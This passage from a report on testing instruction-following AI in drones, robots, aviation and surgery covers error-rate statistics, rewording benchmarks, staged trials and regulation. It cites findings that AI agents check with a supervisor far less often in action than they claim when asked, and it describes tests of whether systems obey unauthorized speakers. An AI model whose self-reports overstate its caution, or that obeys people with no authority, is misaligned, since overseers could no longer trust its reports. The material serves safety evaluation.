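At a rate of 2%, the supervisor could expect 24 misreadings per shift. Most would be harmless, but *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that a misread instruction can cause errors in an agent's later actions. If a drone has gone to the wrong tank, "now check the other one" sends it to the wrong tank again.

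A second check can reduce the amount of testing needed. If the software misreads 1 instruction in 100 and the supervisor misses 1 in 100 of the wrong commands that the drone reads out, only 1 instruction in 10,000 results in an uncaught wrong command. Supporting each rate takes only about 300 error-free trials. But multiplying the rates is valid only if the supervisor is no worse at catching the software's actual mistakes than at catching those in the test, so testers have to measure the supervisor's performance on mistakes the software really makes.

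### Why 30,000 trials may count as 5,000

Like a conformal guarantee, the bound applies only to instructions that resemble those in the test, so a bound based on recordings from calm conditions doesn't apply in an emergency.

The trials also have to be independent, which recordings from the same person are not. If 300 people give 100 instructions each, an accent or habit that causes one error will probably cause several. A common rough correction divides the number of trials by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's errors. With a correlation of only 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so the 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 5,000 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000.

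More speakers and more sites are therefore worth more than extra recordings of the same people.

### From recordings to limited service

A sensible sequence starts with tests that can't hurt anyone:

| Stage | Faults it can reveal | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | Misheard words, missing details | Replies to the machine's questions |
| The same request reworded | Dependence on one phrasing | Phrasings that nobody thought of |
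| Accents and added noise | Weakness with particular voices or sounds | Speech under stress |
| Conflicting instructions | Obeying the wrong person or order | Conflicts specific to one site |
| Simulation with operators | Confusing questions, habitual approval | Fatigue over months of use |
| Silent running beside people | Errors on live speech | Anything that follows from acting |
| Limited service | Errors with real consequences | Commands outside the limits |

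Tests with conflicting instructions should include some from people who have no right to give orders. Six of Derner's unsafe instructions come from a visitor, an unknown person, or text on a label or sign. He wrote his instructions in sets of four on the same theme, with one clear, one ambiguous, one infeasible and one unsafe, so that the software couldn't succeed by recognising the topic.

Tests need matched scenarios, which differ in one important feature, because a crude rule can do well without them. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested when office-style AI agents should act and when they should ask. A simple keyword rule, which the author wrote after seeing the scenarios, agreed with the human annotators more often than eight of ten language models did. But when one important feature changed, such as whether the user could undo the action, the rule's decision changed in only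 9 of 48 pairs.

Tests must also have the software carry out tasks, at least in a simulator. All ten of Pochampally's models stopped to ask less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A developer who only asks a model whether it would check with the supervisor first could therefore expect it to check ten times as often as it really does.

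During silent running, the software listens to live instructions and records what it would have done, while people work as before. The site in the earlier example would collect 30,000 instructions in 25 shifts. If 1 in 100 is dangerous to misread, that gives only 300 such instructions, enough to support a claim of a 1% failure rate on them. Silent running also can't test clarification, because the software doesn't ask its questions aloud and so gets no answers.

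Limited service could begin with commands that are easy to reverse, such as turning a camera. Site managers should decide beforehand how many errors will stop the trial, since people who have spent months on a system will be tempted to excuse its mistakes.

A site that changes its model needs to repeat at least some of the tests. Derner notes that the models he used have no dated version names, so a provider could update one without changing its name. A site that relies on a provider's model therefore needs either a fixed version or a standard set of tests to rerun regularly.

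### The same request in other words

Rewording tests are cheap, and recent ones have uncovered very large failures. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Para*, tested robot models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The robots had learned a set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as turning on a stove. All the tasks start from the same scene, so only the instruction shows which one the person wants. The researchers wrote 4,092 rewordings and tested seven set-ups, including these five:

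| Robot model | Success with the training wording | Success with new wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 97.6% | 71.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.9% | 64.7% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% |

New names for objects, such as "cooktop" for "stove", did more damage than new ways of phrasing the action.

A buyer could not have told from the standard test how well these models handle reworded instructions. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six released models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, and their average success rates on the standard tasks were within 1.58 percentage points of one another. On Kim and colleagues' rewordings, the same models' success rates ranged from 51% to 82%.

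Changing one word of an instruction can make a robot fail most of the time. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) reports that one simulated robot succeeded every time when told to "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Another put a "purple eggplant" on a sponge in 69% of trials, but in only 8% when the instruction left out "purple". Watts and Cui searched for large differences, so these are extreme cases. With ordinary rewordings of familiar tasks, the first robot still succeeded 93.6% of the time.

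Their remedy is to have a language model rewrite each instruction in words the robot handles well, which raised the 93.6% to 97.8%. Rewriting didn't help the same robot with tasks outside its training. It can also introduce an error, such as changing "hot plate" to "stove" in a kitchen that has both.

Rewording tests have a serious weakness because a robot that ignores its instructions will pass them. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that rewording instructions made little difference to the robots they tested, and further experiments showed that the robots tended to ignore language completely. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), robots made the same movements even when the instruction was nonsense. Testers therefore also need to change the meaning of the instructions. "Inspect the water tank" and "take a look at the water tank" should produce the same flight, but "inspect the fuel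 tank" should produce a different one.

Researchers disagree about why robots fail when an instruction is reworded. Kim and colleagues attribute 80% to 96% of failures to the robot misidentifying the task, because its movements were far from those of a successful run. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) finds that a robot can still choose the right object when a word is replaced with a synonym, but then fail to finish. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers replaced one of the model's internal signals with the one produced by the original wording, and success rose from 60% to 96%. The model had evidently kept the meaning, but a later stage mishandled it. Safety testers should record which kind of failure occurred, because a drone that hovers uselessly beside the water tank is much less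 dangerous than one that flies to the fuel tank.

Language models that control software have similar problems. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) gave ten models about 11,150 variants of 1,530 questions. Paraphrases and synonyms made answers inconsistent about 20 percentage points more often than changes in layout or order did. Without the Qwen models, the difference was 11 points.

The developer's own wording also affects what a model does. When Pochampally put the same decision to models in five equivalent formats, how often they acted varied by 4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 for a small open model. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), a model said it needed an instruction in 60%, 0% or 100% of runs, depending on the prompt's wording. Each wording had only ten runs, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 0% and 100%.

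These effects aren't universal. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable shift in four models across 262 reworded questions about protecting a living being or an object. Developers can't assume either result, so they have to test their own system.

Test designers usually have one language model reword the instructions and another discard any rewording that changes the meaning. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes such a procedure. It can produce stilted sentences, such as one about a bowl that ends "its new spot is on the plate". Real supervisors are more likely to say too little. The filter removes instructions that leave out needed details, so a separate test has to cover them. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), an agent received 111 requests that fitted two possible steps, and the correct response was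 to do neither. It carried out one of the steps in 23 to 45 of the cases, depending on the set-up.

The robot results here show that a score based on one wording per task is almost no evidence that a robot understands instructions. The results all come from simulated tabletops, so they don't give a failure rate for drones.

### What official bodies ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the most direct official guidance on misunderstood speech in its concept paper on machine learning, which has no legal force. Under the paper's design objectives, a system that people talk to should acknowledge what the user intends and be able to resolve a misunderstanding. The objectives don't specify an acceptable error rate.

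Binding rules are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They address human factors and cover both AI that assists people and AI that works jointly with them (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the framework to each area of aviation (Bailey, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). EASA lists regulations on air traffic management, controller licensing and drone airspace among those affected. In September 2026, it still described the next issue of its concept paper as "proposed" (EASA, 2026).

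The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) recommends introducing AI step by step, starting where the risk is low, which supports a staged trial. It also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, since people remain responsible for it. However, it has no specific test for misunderstood instructions.

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires realistic testing and further testing after changes. A weapon must keep an engagement within limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. This is close to requiring the weapon to ask for clarification, but the directive concerns limits on time, place and circumstances, and doesn't require the weapon to detect that an order is ambiguous. It also excludes unarmed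 platforms, so it wouldn't cover a scout drone that misreads an order and reveals its unit's position.

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on human factors (2016) asks manufacturers to watch at least 15 representative people from each group of users perform critical tasks in realistic conditions. These tests can reveal that surgeons find a voice command confusing, but they aren't meant to measure rare errors and do so poorly. If 15 surgeons each give one instruction and the robot understands them all, its failure rate could still be 18%. The guidance is mainly about users' mistakes, so it implies, but doesn't explicitly request, a test of whether the robot misinterprets good instructions.

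The EU AI Act also covers misunderstandings only by implication. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including errors that arise when people interact with them. Developers must test these systems against metrics and probability thresholds they set in advance, and design them so that people can oversee and stop them. These duties now start in December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and in August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. As adopted in 2024, the Act put medical devices that need outside assessment in the second group. The Act affects aviation mainly through EASA's rules and excludes military systems.

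The Act doesn't say what the thresholds should be. A developer who chose a limit of 3% for unsafe actions could meet it with 142 clean trials, while a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000. Regulators should therefore ask for the reason behind the threshold as well as the test result.

### What is in use

The newest uses of AI announced for American control towers leave the decisions to people. *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Midwest Air Traffic Control Service announced on 1 December 2026 that it would adopt ZEE, an AI model from the aircraft maker Archer Aviation. Midwest runs more than 100 facilities in the US and abroad, including towers under contract to the FAA. Its staff will use ZEE to search transcripts of radio calls, investigate incidents and prepare training exercises. There is no start date. If the software writes "climb" instead of "descend",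 an investigator can replay the recording, and the mistake will not have caused any aircraft to move.

A transcript in the cockpit carries more risk. Archer and Jeppesen ForeFlight, which makes navigation software for pilots, are developing live transcription on an iPad. Ryan (2026), in *ForeFlight to Add AI-Powered ATC Transcriptions*, says the project is in initial testing on recorded radio calls, with no accuracy figures so far. One aim is to help private pilots notice readback errors. A pilot who missed an altitude may trust the one on the screen, so the test should measure how pilots respond to wrong transcripts as well as how many words are wrong. In separate research at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, tuning a speech recogniser for aviation cut its word error rate from about 80% to under 15%, which could still leave an error in many transmissions.

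Other AI tools for air traffic may have little to do with speech. TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive* reported in September 2026 that US officials were about to launch one in Washington, DC. The FAA is also buying software from Air Space Intelligence, a company known for predicting traffic and suggesting routes. Its chief executive spoke to Rose (2026) in *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*

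Training simulators act on spoken instructions, and a misunderstanding there can teach a bad habit but can't cause a real collision. UFA, whose voice software lets trainee controllers speak to simulated aircraft, is adding AI features, according to Halldale's *AI Voice Technology Enhances Air Traffic Simulation*. Halldale's *AI-Powered ATC Integration Coming to Flight Simulators* reports that ELITE is developing AI controllers for pilots to talk to. Simulators could also supply developers with thousands of examples of people correcting speech-recognition errors.

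Real aircraft that act on a controller's speech are at an earlier stage. The US company Merlin has flown test aircraft, with safety pilots aboard, to develop an automated pilot that can understand controllers' spoken instructions. Garmin's Autoland, which is already in service, can land a small aircraft when the pilot is incapacitated. It announces its plans over the radio but doesn't take spoken instructions from controllers, so other traffic has to keep out of its way. That is acceptable in a rare emergency but not at a busy airport every day.

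Surgery has used voice control since the 1990s, when surgeons could move a robot arm called AESOP with short commands such as "move left". The arm held a camera instead of a blade, and there were few commands, which each surgeon recorded in advance. A small set of commands is much easier to test than free speech, because testers can try every command many times with every surgeon.

Newer research robots accept ordinary sentences and can cut tissue. *SRT-H* (2025), from a team led by Johns Hopkins University, describes a robot that clipped and cut the duct and artery in tests on eight gallbladders removed from pigs, succeeding every time. People can correct this robot in plain language, but it completed the eight procedures without their help, so the result doesn't show how well it follows a surgeon's instructions. Eight successes are also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate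 of up to 31%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 procedures without a failure. Testing how well the robot follows instructions would take separate trials in which surgeons give ambiguous instructions and change their minds.
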